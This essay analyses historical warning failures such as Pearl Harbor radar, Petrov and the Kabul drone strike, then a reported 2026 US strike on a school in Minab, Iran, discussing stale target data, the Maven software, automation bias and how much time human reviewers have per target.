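Four episodes are documented well enough to trace how people reasoned in such situations. They are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often staffs misjudge alerts.

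### Opana Point, 1941

On 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were running a mobile Army radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they kept the set on for Elliott to practise. At 7:02 they picked up an echo about 136 miles to the north, from the Japanese force on its way to attack Pearl Harbor. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, the echo was the largest Lockard had ever seen, and he checked the set for faults before deciding that it was a flight of aircraft.

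In the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Elliott recalled that Lockard at first saw no need to report the reading because their working hours were over. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre, so Elliott tried the ordinary line, and the switchboard operator eventually found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler.

Tyler was a fighter pilot on his second turn at this duty. He told the Roberts Commission that he did not know what his duties were and that no controller was present (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). When the radar operator told him about a large number of aircraft, Tyler thought for a moment and replied, "Well, don't worry about it."

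Tyler had inferred that the aircraft were friendly because he believed American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland. Driving to work, he had heard a local radio station playing through the night. The National WWII Museum, which recorded his oral history, explains that the station played music without announcements when B-17s were flying in. He was right about the bombers, which arrived during the attack on almost the same course as the Japanese. In the oral history, Tyler was certain that the radar had found the B-17s, but in testimony only weeks after the attack he said that the aircraft "probably might be friendly craft". The testimony is probably closer to what he thought at the time, and if he was only fairly sure, he had more reason to check.

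The obvious check was to ask how many bombers were coming and whether they could account for the largest echo the operator had ever seen. Tyler had no official notice of the flight, so he would have had to telephone someone who did, and he later said he was not going to wake his commander at 7:15. It is unclear how much a call would have achieved. The bombs began to fall about half an hour later, and Tyler agreed that no fighters were standing by, but half an hour is enough time to get crews to their guns.

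The staff missed a second chance to use the dismissed report once the attack began. Elliott's log could show the direction the aircraft had come from, and so where to look for the Japanese fleet, but he testified that nobody outside his own camp asked him about it that day. For the same reason, a watch centre that learns of a cable break should go back to the alerts it closed in the hours before.

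### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly inferred that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so mainly because he believed a real American attack would involve a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing, though it could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.

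Petrov did much the same thing as Tyler, though people often present his decision as human judgment at its best. Both men received an alarming report, compared it with what they expected and dismissed it. Petrov had better reasons. He expected a real attack to be much larger than the one the alert reported, whereas the size of the echo at Opana should have made Tyler less confident. The base rate also supported Petrov, because surprise nuclear attacks are much rarer than faults in warning systems. But an attacker might have started with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, and Petrov would then have dismissed a real attack by the same reasoning.

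In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50 and said he was never absolutely sure. He thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers taught to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If so, the outcome depended on who was on shift that night, which is a serious flaw in a warning system. Accounts disagree about what he did next. According to a news report held by the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify his superiors, while the BBC reports that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction.

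If the BBC's version is right, Petrov gave headquarters his conclusion but didn't mention his doubts about it. It would have been better to report that the system showed five launches, that he thought they were false and why, and that radar should confirm or rule them out within minutes. It is also doubtful that he prevented a war. Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so passing on the alarm would not necessarily have led to a launch.

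### A white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike on a car they had followed for eight hours. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that his staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of the intelligence was conflicting. One recurring detail was that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla.

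At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound the staff had linked to the group, and the people in the car collected a bag. Up to six drones were watching the compound, and the staff had them follow the car. The staff watched its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, pick up passengers, stop at several buildings, unload jugs and load the boot with what looked to them like explosives. At 4:53 p.m., the staff fired on the car while it was parked about three kilometres from the airport.

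The staff believed the car was the one in the intelligence reports, so ordinary acts looked sinister to them, and they inferred that they were watching preparations for a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, gave the bag as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks. It was a computer bag, and the airport bomber had also used one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Said thought that the intelligence itself had probably been sound and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car.

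McKenzie defended the process by saying that the strike was not rushed, because the staff had checked the car against all available intelligence for eight hours. He also said that they lacked the time to establish a pattern of life, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim. Without a pattern of life, the staff had little basis for judging whether the driver's day was unusual. An innocent aid worker would also collect colleagues, visit offices and load supplies, so most of what they saw was about as likely if the driver was innocent as if he was a threat (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

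The most useful check was to find out who occupied the buildings where the car stopped. Investigators later established that one compound housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation. Someone could also have looked again for civilians before firing. Said found evidence of a child on video from two minutes before the strike. But Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he stressed he had weeks to study the footage, while the staff had hours.

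After the missile hit, the staff misread the fireball too. It was larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and they took it as confirmation that the car had carried explosives. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

### The night before 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army published its main inquiries into the attack in early 2025. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that army intelligence and the regional command received at least five warning signs the previous evening and night, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* adds that operatives were entering tunnels, and Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into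 Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* says that soldiers watching the border had reported unusual activity.

Officers found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before. The SIM cards are the clearest example. A separate inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that 45 cards came into use between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). Agents discounted them because a similar number had come into use at the same time the year before. That was a fair reason to give the cards less weight, but it did not explain the rocket units or the tunnels.

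Shin Bet warned other agencies at 3:03 a.m. that the signs could point to an offensive, and it sent a small team south. Senior army officers conferred during the night and decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom Hamas killed that day.

These decisions were based on the belief that Hamas did not want a war, according to DW's report on the army's findings. Hamas had organised riots at the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was unusually quiet. Software trained on the summer's Fridays might well have flagged this as an anomaly. The officers, influenced by their belief about Hamas, took it as a sign of calm, and one told investigators that there was nothing to write in the daily report.

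Earlier decisions had also limited what the sensors could pick up. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had for years concentrated on Hamas's leaders, and its policy was not to actively follow lower-ranking commanders or fighters. Thousands of fighters could therefore prepare without producing many alerts. Planners had expected a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

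The army's investigators thought an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen the whole picture. Different officers held different parts of it, partly to protect secret sources, and nobody made a structured assessment. Israel National News, citing journalist Ayala Hasson's report on a later review team's findings, says the head of military intelligence had rejected a request for a meeting about the SIM cards as "unnecessary". A meeting could have compared the signs with "Jericho Wall", a Hamas attack plan that Israeli intelligence already had. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's chief of staff did not know about the plan.

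The officers could also have asked what would happen if the alarm were false. One worry was that visible preparations would show Hamas what Israel could detect. The investigators concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without revealing its sources, so a false alarm would probably only have disrupted the holiday for a few hundred soldiers.

### Fitting the evidence to the belief

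In all four cases, people fitted new evidence to something they already believed. Whether this is a mistake depends on how they do it. Officers need prior knowledge to interpret an alert, and Petrov's prior belief served him well.

One error is to count an observation as support for a belief just because it fits, without asking whether it would fit the alternative equally well. This happened in Kabul. Watching a driver for eight hours adds very little evidence if an innocent driver would have done the same things.

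Another mistake is to explain signs away one at a time. Suppose an officer starts the night thinking that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. A single sign raises the chance to about 2 per cent, which may seem too low to justify waking a general. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 32, which raises the chance to about 24 per cent. But an officer who explains away each sign and goes back to 1 per cent before considering the next will never get above 2 per cent. The signs in Gaza were not independent, because a Hamas exercise would have produced several at once, so together they would have raised the chance by less than this calculation suggests. Even so, it is much better to ask whether the signs together indicate an exercise or an attack than to ask separate questions about SIM cards, rockets and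 tunnels.

General advice to be more sceptical or more alert would not help much. More scepticism about threats might have saved the family in Kabul, but the officers at Opana and in Gaza were already too sceptical.

### Dissent, written alternatives and escalation

Said recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing and better assessment of whether civilians are present, but only for urgent defensive strikes in cities. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises these recommendations as modest and vague, which seems fair, since "a procedure" could take many forms.

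One candidate is assigned dissent, in which a staff member must argue against the leading explanation. There was time for this in Kabul, and someone assigned to argue that the driver was innocent would have had a strong reason to ask whose offices he was visiting. But a dissenter who objects to everything soon becomes another source of false alarms, and colleagues can discount objections they know are part of the job. Israeli military intelligence set up a department for assigned dissent after the surprise attack of 1973, but it did not prevent the surprise of 2023. The role is probably most useful if the dissenter has to name a check that the staff can carry out in the time available. It would not have helped at Opana, where Tyler was the only officer in the room.

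Writing down alternative explanations takes fewer resources, and one person can do it alone. Before closing or escalating a serious alert, the analyst writes down two explanations, a rough probability for each, and one thing that would be different if the favoured explanation were wrong. For Tyler, that might have been the number of aircraft. In Gaza, each explanation would have had to cover all the signs together. But people can write down a weak alternative just to reject it. A supervisor can catch some of this by comparing the probabilities with what happened. If alerts that an analyst marked as 10 per cent likely to be serious turn out to be serious a third of the time, the analyst is too ready to accept harmless explanations. This check works for common alerts but not for surprise attacks, which are too rare to provide enough cases.

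Junior staff also need a way to take a report further when someone dismisses it. Lockard testified that he and Elliott argued with the officer only as far as they "thought was reasonably safe". In Israel, a review committee accepted that the border observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war, according to Israel National News. The support teams in the Kabul operation could add context only through a secure chat.

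The congressional committee on Pearl Harbor raised the same problem in 1946. Its assistant counsel, Edward Morgan, drafted 25 lessons, which *Can Pearl Harbor Teach Lessons for the Organizations and Companies of Today* (Sherkow, 2018) rewords for other organisations. Morgan found no instance of a subordinate asking for clarification of an ambiguous message from Washington. He also thought commanders had worried too much about what Japan might do and too little about what it was able to do. His point about capability applies well to Gaza, but only as a guide to precautions. Almost any cargo ship can cut a cable, so people monitoring cables would have thousands of suspects a day if they treated capability as proof of a threat.

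Morgan also rejected the idea that repeated warnings dull people's alertness. Experiments on false alarms have had mixed results and don't show that he was right, and an unlimited right to escalate could overwhelm a commander with reports. A watch centre could instead let any analyst send a dismissed alert to a second officer outside the immediate chain of command, who must reply within a set time and give a reason. That officer needs the training and authority to act, which Tyler lacked. If the second officer rarely receives an alert, the commander should find out whether the analysts agree with their supervisors or have stopped arguing with them.

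## Checking the intelligence before a strike: the Minab school case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US intelligence still listed the school as part of a naval base. The mistake was in the records, whereas the staff in Kabul misread a car while they were watching it. An American analyst had noticed about seven years earlier that the building in Minab had changed, and several agencies shared the job of checking the record before the strike.

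Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not released its inquiry as of late September 2026. Airwars (2026) reports that, as of June, the US military had not formally admitted causing the deaths and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

### The death toll

At least 157 people died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, identified all of them by name. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the group's range as 157 to 168 deaths and reports that 26 of the dead adults worked at the school.

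Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and soon raised the figure to 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered it to 156. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* gives one fewer because the prosecutor's count includes a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials gave a higher figure of at least 175 in March, and CNN later cited state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults had died. CNN's figure for children is probably the old overall total, since neither Airwars nor the prosecutor counts more than 123 children.

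School staff had started calling parents to collect their children when the first missile struck. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. If so, nobody had time to reconsider between the two, and any useful check had to happen before the launch.

### How the old label survived

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) determined from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Other images showed that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were now blue and pink.

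Bloomberg investigated the strike in September 2026. A partisan newsletter summarized that investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). According to the summary, the walls were complete and the separate entrances were in place by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

The American analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times story. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A US official separately told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the finding did not spread widely enough among military and intelligence staffs.

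The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The DIA sent US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, data that coded the building as military. Officers there used the outdated data to produce the strike coordinates. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on the US target list, and Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The missiles therefore probably hit where the planners had aimed them, so more accurate weapons would not have saved the children.

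Reports differ on how old the evidence was. The Decoder, citing the Times, says the imagery was seven years old. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Xinhua account of CNN's reporting, describes ten-year-old intelligence. The difference matters because a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, after the playground markings appeared. An analyst who looked at it closely could probably have recognised a school, so the failure would be that nobody compared the image with the label. An image from before the fence went up would have contained no such clue, though change detection software could have compared it with a recent one.

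### Five explanations

Reporters have explained the error in five main ways. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news outlet Semafor, argued against blaming AI. The Los Angeles Times had published its story about the analyst's note by 29 June, when LampLighter (2026) posted the story's opening on a discussion site in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*. CNN and Bloomberg followed.

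| Report | Main explanation | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | The DIA supplied an outdated label that nobody verified | US officials and people briefed on the preliminary findings |
| Albergotti in Semafor, March | Analysts missed the changes or failed to record them | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Los Angeles Times, June | An analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | People familiar with the matter |
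| CNN, July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | Three unnamed sources, two of whom gave "expediency" as the reason |
| Bloomberg, September | Old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven | Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry |

These explanations are mostly compatible. An analyst could record the change in the wrong place, the DIA could pass on the old label, and commanders could then approve the target without rechecking it. But the sources for the central claims are all anonymous, so readers can't tell whether two reports rely on the same person, or whether a source works for an agency that would benefit from blaming another.

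The accounts conflict most clearly over whether the reviewers had any reason to doubt the target. Albergotti writes that they would have had little reason to unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. CNN's sources, as quoted by Common Dreams, say that senior officers received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Yuan adds that both MIDB and MARS clearly showed that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. CNN's account is more specific and came almost four months later, so it is probably more accurate. If it is right, the commanders approved the targets despite a warning.

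But the warning may not have been very informative. If most old Iranian targets carried the same one, officers could not have learned from it that this building was a school. It would have been like an alert with a threshold so low that nearly everything triggers it.

Analysts did not have time to update the intelligence on every target. Yuan reports that Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and that staff first updated the intelligence on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. Starting with these made military sense, because a missile fired at a launcher's old position is wasted. But this approach did not account for the danger to civilians, which can be greatest at fixed buildings that nobody has checked for years. Planners could have left those buildings off the first day's list. The buildings would still have been there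 a week later, although the people and equipment inside might have moved, making a later strike less useful.

### Whether AI was to blame

AI probably did not choose the school. Albergotti's sources thought the compound came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The officials said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

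Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. The school was easy to find; Reuters located it in Iranian business listings. But Central Command already had an AI-enabled platform, Maven, and Bloomberg reported that some staff there expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, which it did not do. Albergotti suggests this may be because the military had designed most of its targeting AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones already on a list.

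Relying on software for a check it does not perform is a form of automation bias. Staff could make this error by taking the absence of an alert from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, even without accepting a bad recommendation from it.

According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. A French trade site titled its article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* ("Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI is the cause"). Both headlines overstate the finding, since the articles themselves list over-reliance on Maven as one of several contributing factors.

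Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its denial of responsibility for the data is reasonable, since the DIA maintains the official database. Whether the software should have detected the problem depends on what Palantir had agreed to provide and what it had told users to expect. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so the failure would lie in how somebody configured them. That would shift some of the blame from Palantir to the command, but only if Maven had those functions and Central Command could switch them on.

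It is also unclear whether CNN's report of warnings conflicts with Bloomberg's report that Maven gave none. Both can be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If that platform was Maven, the software did warn its users, and Bloomberg's sources are wrong or are talking about a different kind of alert. A record of what appeared on the officers' screens would show which account is correct.

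### Target vetting

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

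Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the six phases of the US targeting cycle, from setting objectives to assessing the results. It places the Minab failure in the second phase, target development, when staff must confirm that each target is a lawful military objective. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command, but they assess the target as the file describes it. If the file describes a school as a naval building, a lawyer can review it carefully and still approve the strike.

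Just Security reads the doctrine as requiring current data and a review of all sources, which seems to conflict with calling vetting optional. The two are compatible if officers have a general duty to use current data but don't have to request vetting, the separate check that would show whether they did. In that case, an officer under pressure can treat the DIA's label as sufficient.

The Times describes a similar division of labour. The DIA supplies target data, and Central Command is supposed to check them. When the data are old, intelligence officers are expected to update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. With so many people responsible, each can assume that somebody else has checked. This happened in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified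 the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

Adding reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old targets have changed to civilian use, and each of three reviewers can catch 80 per cent of such changes. If they work from separate sources and make independent mistakes, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of the 50, which is less than one target. If the second and third reviewers only reread the record that the first one used, all three are likely to miss the same ten targets, though the paperwork would show three completed reviews in both cases.

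### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

US forces had tried to add more independent checks. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists several improvements from recent years, including multiple intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian environment around a target. The Pentagon then cut many of the people who did this work.

Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command later restored only a handful of positions during the Iran operations. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

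The Pentagon's central office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The office has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, but defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

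Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until losing the job in the cuts, told AP that the cuts also ended its work on no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former employee has a reason to stress the damage, but Bryant also said something that reflects poorly on the programme, which is that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while the centre was still working on it.

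That admission makes it harder to say that a full team would have saved the school. The label had been wrong for years before the cuts, including the period when the Pentagon was building up the programme. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to check who was using the buildings around a target, and one person could hardly do that for every site on a wartime target list.

### The unpublished inquiry

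The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has kept it since. In July they demanded its release, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

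The military also skipped a routine intelligence review, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in up to three stages. The first two, which analysts completed within a week, establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, which the DIA usually does, analysts examine all relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July.

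A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together, but another CNN source said they could have. The official blamed the later delay on having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. That could explain why the inquiry took longer than the one into the Kabul strike, which the Pentagon publicly explained in less than a month, but it is a poor reason to withhold the lessons from people who are still choosing targets. CNN's sources said that Central Command shared what the interviews had revealed with only a handful of officers, even as strikes on Iran continued.

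Just Security reports that the UN human rights chief and several UN experts called for an independent investigation. According to Erfan, the UN has since said that the attack probably meets the legal definition of a war crime.

### What Maven does now

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies in the military's own records, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

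Maven still cannot correct the official database. This limit makes sense because an automatic edit could spread a software error to everyone who uses the database, and an opponent could invent a school in online listings to protect a real headquarters. But it also means that a person has to make each correction, or the old label will remain for the next planners.

| Reported failure | Relevant change | What remains |
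|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | Maven looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence | It can find such a note only if it has access to the tool |
| The official label was wrong | None that corrects the database | Somebody has to enter the correction |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Stricter procedures for refreshing targets | Commanders may be able to bypass the new flags too |
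| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | It now flags inconsistencies | Staff may rely on it even more |
| The civilian-harm team lost nine of its ten people | More public information for analysts | Analysts still need time to use it |

The last row affects all the others because each flag creates work. Suppose the new version examines the same 1,000 old targets. It flags 45 of the 50 now in civilian use and 10 per cent of the other 950, perhaps because of a new roof or a moved fence. About a third of these 140 flags are correct. If each flag takes half an hour to resolve, ten people can finish in seven hours, but one person needs almost nine eight-hour shifts. The system would also miss five civilian buildings, so the absence of a flag would not prove that a target was safe to strike.

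These rates are invented, and The Yeshiva World gives no real ones for the new version. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was putting civilian protection at the centre of its pitch. A buyer could reasonably ask Palantir to run the software on old target files with known errors, including the original Minab file, and report how many errors the software misses.

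### A checklist for old targets

The reported failures suggest four requirements for a fixed target before a commander approves it:

1. The file gives the date of the newest evidence about how people use the building.
2. A second source, which does not derive from the target database, supports the military label.
3. One named person is responsible for each check and for sending corrections to the database.
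4. Someone with authority answers every warning about the target in writing before approval.

The date in the first requirement has to be the date of the evidence itself. A file can look current because somebody opened and saved it last month, even though its newest image is seven years old. The age limit should also depend on the site. An isolated missile silo is unlikely to become a school, but a building on the edge of a base in a town might, so evidence about that building should expire much sooner.

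For the second requirement, an analyst could check recent imagery alongside maps, business listings and school websites. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to do part of this automatically and send any discrepancies to a person. If a school is listed at the site, approval should stop until someone investigates. Finding no listing is only weak evidence that a building isn't civilian, because many civilian buildings aren't listed online.

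Making one person responsible for checking the intelligence helps keep agencies from assuming that another has already done it. That person needs access to the other agencies' tools and the authority to take a target off the list. Otherwise, naming them only helps investigators assign blame afterward. They should remain responsible until the correction appears in the database. In 2019 the analyst did the difficult part by spotting the school, but the label stayed the same.

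The fourth requirement would have mattered most if CNN's account is right. An officer could answer a warning by refreshing the evidence, removing the target or recording why the strike cannot wait. The last option is necessary because a mobile launcher about to fire may leave no time for a new satellite image. But that option would be much harder to justify for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade. The software should also require a separate answer for each target, so that a commander in a hurry can't dismiss the warnings for a whole list at once.

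## Keeping human review real as the pace rises

Each target takes minutes to check, and software that finds targets faster does not give reviewers more time to check them. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, finding things was the slow part. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Now that software does much of the searching, human approval is likely to be the slowest step. If the number of proposed targets doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets half as much attention.

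### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters keeps ten review teams working round the clock. Each team has 1,440 minutes a day, so together they have 14,400 minutes to divide among the day's targets.

Suppose also that a proper review of a building takes 25 minutes. The team needs four minutes to read the file, five to compare the newest image with the label, and five to check a source outside the database. It needs six to work out who is nearby and which weapon and time of attack would harm the fewest of them, three for the legal questions, and two to write down the decision.

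| Targets a day | Time per target with ten teams | Teams on duty needed for 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 2 |
| 340 | 42 minutes | 6 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 18 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 87 |

At 1,000 targets a day, a team has time for a little over half of the review. At 5,000, it runs out of time before it finishes reading the file. The last column counts only the teams on duty at one time. Covering three eight-hour shifts takes three times as many, so a column entry of 87 means 261 teams in total.

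Planners can do much of this work months before a war, establishing what a building is, who uses it, how strong its walls are and which weapon would suit it. If that leaves only six minutes of checks on the day of the strike, the same ten teams can handle 2,400 targets. In the Iran war, many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that Central Command had compiled over decades, so a thousand strikes in a day doesn't mean that each target got only a few minutes of human attention in total.

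But a reviewer can't learn from earlier work who is in the building this morning, whether the equipment has moved, or whether yesterday's strikes have made this one pointless. Earlier work also goes out of date, as it did in Minab. A missile launcher that software found an hour ago has no earlier file, so the newest discoveries need the most review, though there is often the least time for it.

### When the queue grows

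Ten teams that spend 25 minutes on each target can review 576 targets a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the backlog grows by 424 a day. After three days, 1,272 files are waiting, which is 53 hours of work for all ten teams, and the evidence in them is getting older. The teams will feel strong pressure to speed up even if nobody orders them to.

Waits become long well before a team reaches its limit, because targets arrive in bunches and some reviews take much longer than others. Under the simplest assumptions in queueing theory, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the team is busy. If reviews take 25 minutes on average, the average wait is 100 minutes when the team is busy 80 per cent of the time, and almost eight hours when it is busy 95 per cent of the time.

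Having all ten teams draw from one shared list would cut that eight-hour wait to about 40 minutes without adding staff or shortening reviews. But teams would no longer specialise in one area or type of target, and a team that knows a town well may notice things that others miss.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that a small staff can handle a high tempo comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, writes that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the more than 2,000 who staffed the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

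Probasco's team watched one development exercise and interviewed people who built and used the system, but the passage about the comparison does not define "performance". It also omits the number of targets, the error rate and the tasks the 2,000 people did. The exercises end with live fire at practice targets, which raise few of the questions that take reviewers longest, such as who lives nearby. The comparison is decent evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour in handling targets, but hardly any evidence about the quality of review.

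Others have repeated the comparison without adding new measurements. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Chad Wahlquist of Palantir refers to "stats" in which 20 people replaced 2,000 intelligence officers. Feldstein (2026) adds in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* that the 2,000 people generated about 20,000 strikes.

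In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Someone working twelve hours a day for those two weeks would have had five minutes per target. That might be enough time to match weapons to targets that others had already checked, but not to check the targets themselves.

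Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to Probasco. Feldstein puts this at one decision every 72 seconds, which is true only if 20 people each handle separate targets. A single decision-maker would have 3.6 seconds per decision. If the 20 people worked in pairs and both had to agree on each target, each pair would have 36 seconds.

The goal is more reasonable than it sounds because the decisions include dismissing targets. If the 20 people spent 20 seconds dismissing each of 900 targets, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. Feldstein plausibly argues that a window of about 70 seconds biases officers towards approval, but offers no evidence that officers in the Iran war worked to that limit.

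### The pace of the Iran war

The United States announced it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that this was "not exclusively down to AI". The software helped staff search data, select targets and pair them with weapons.

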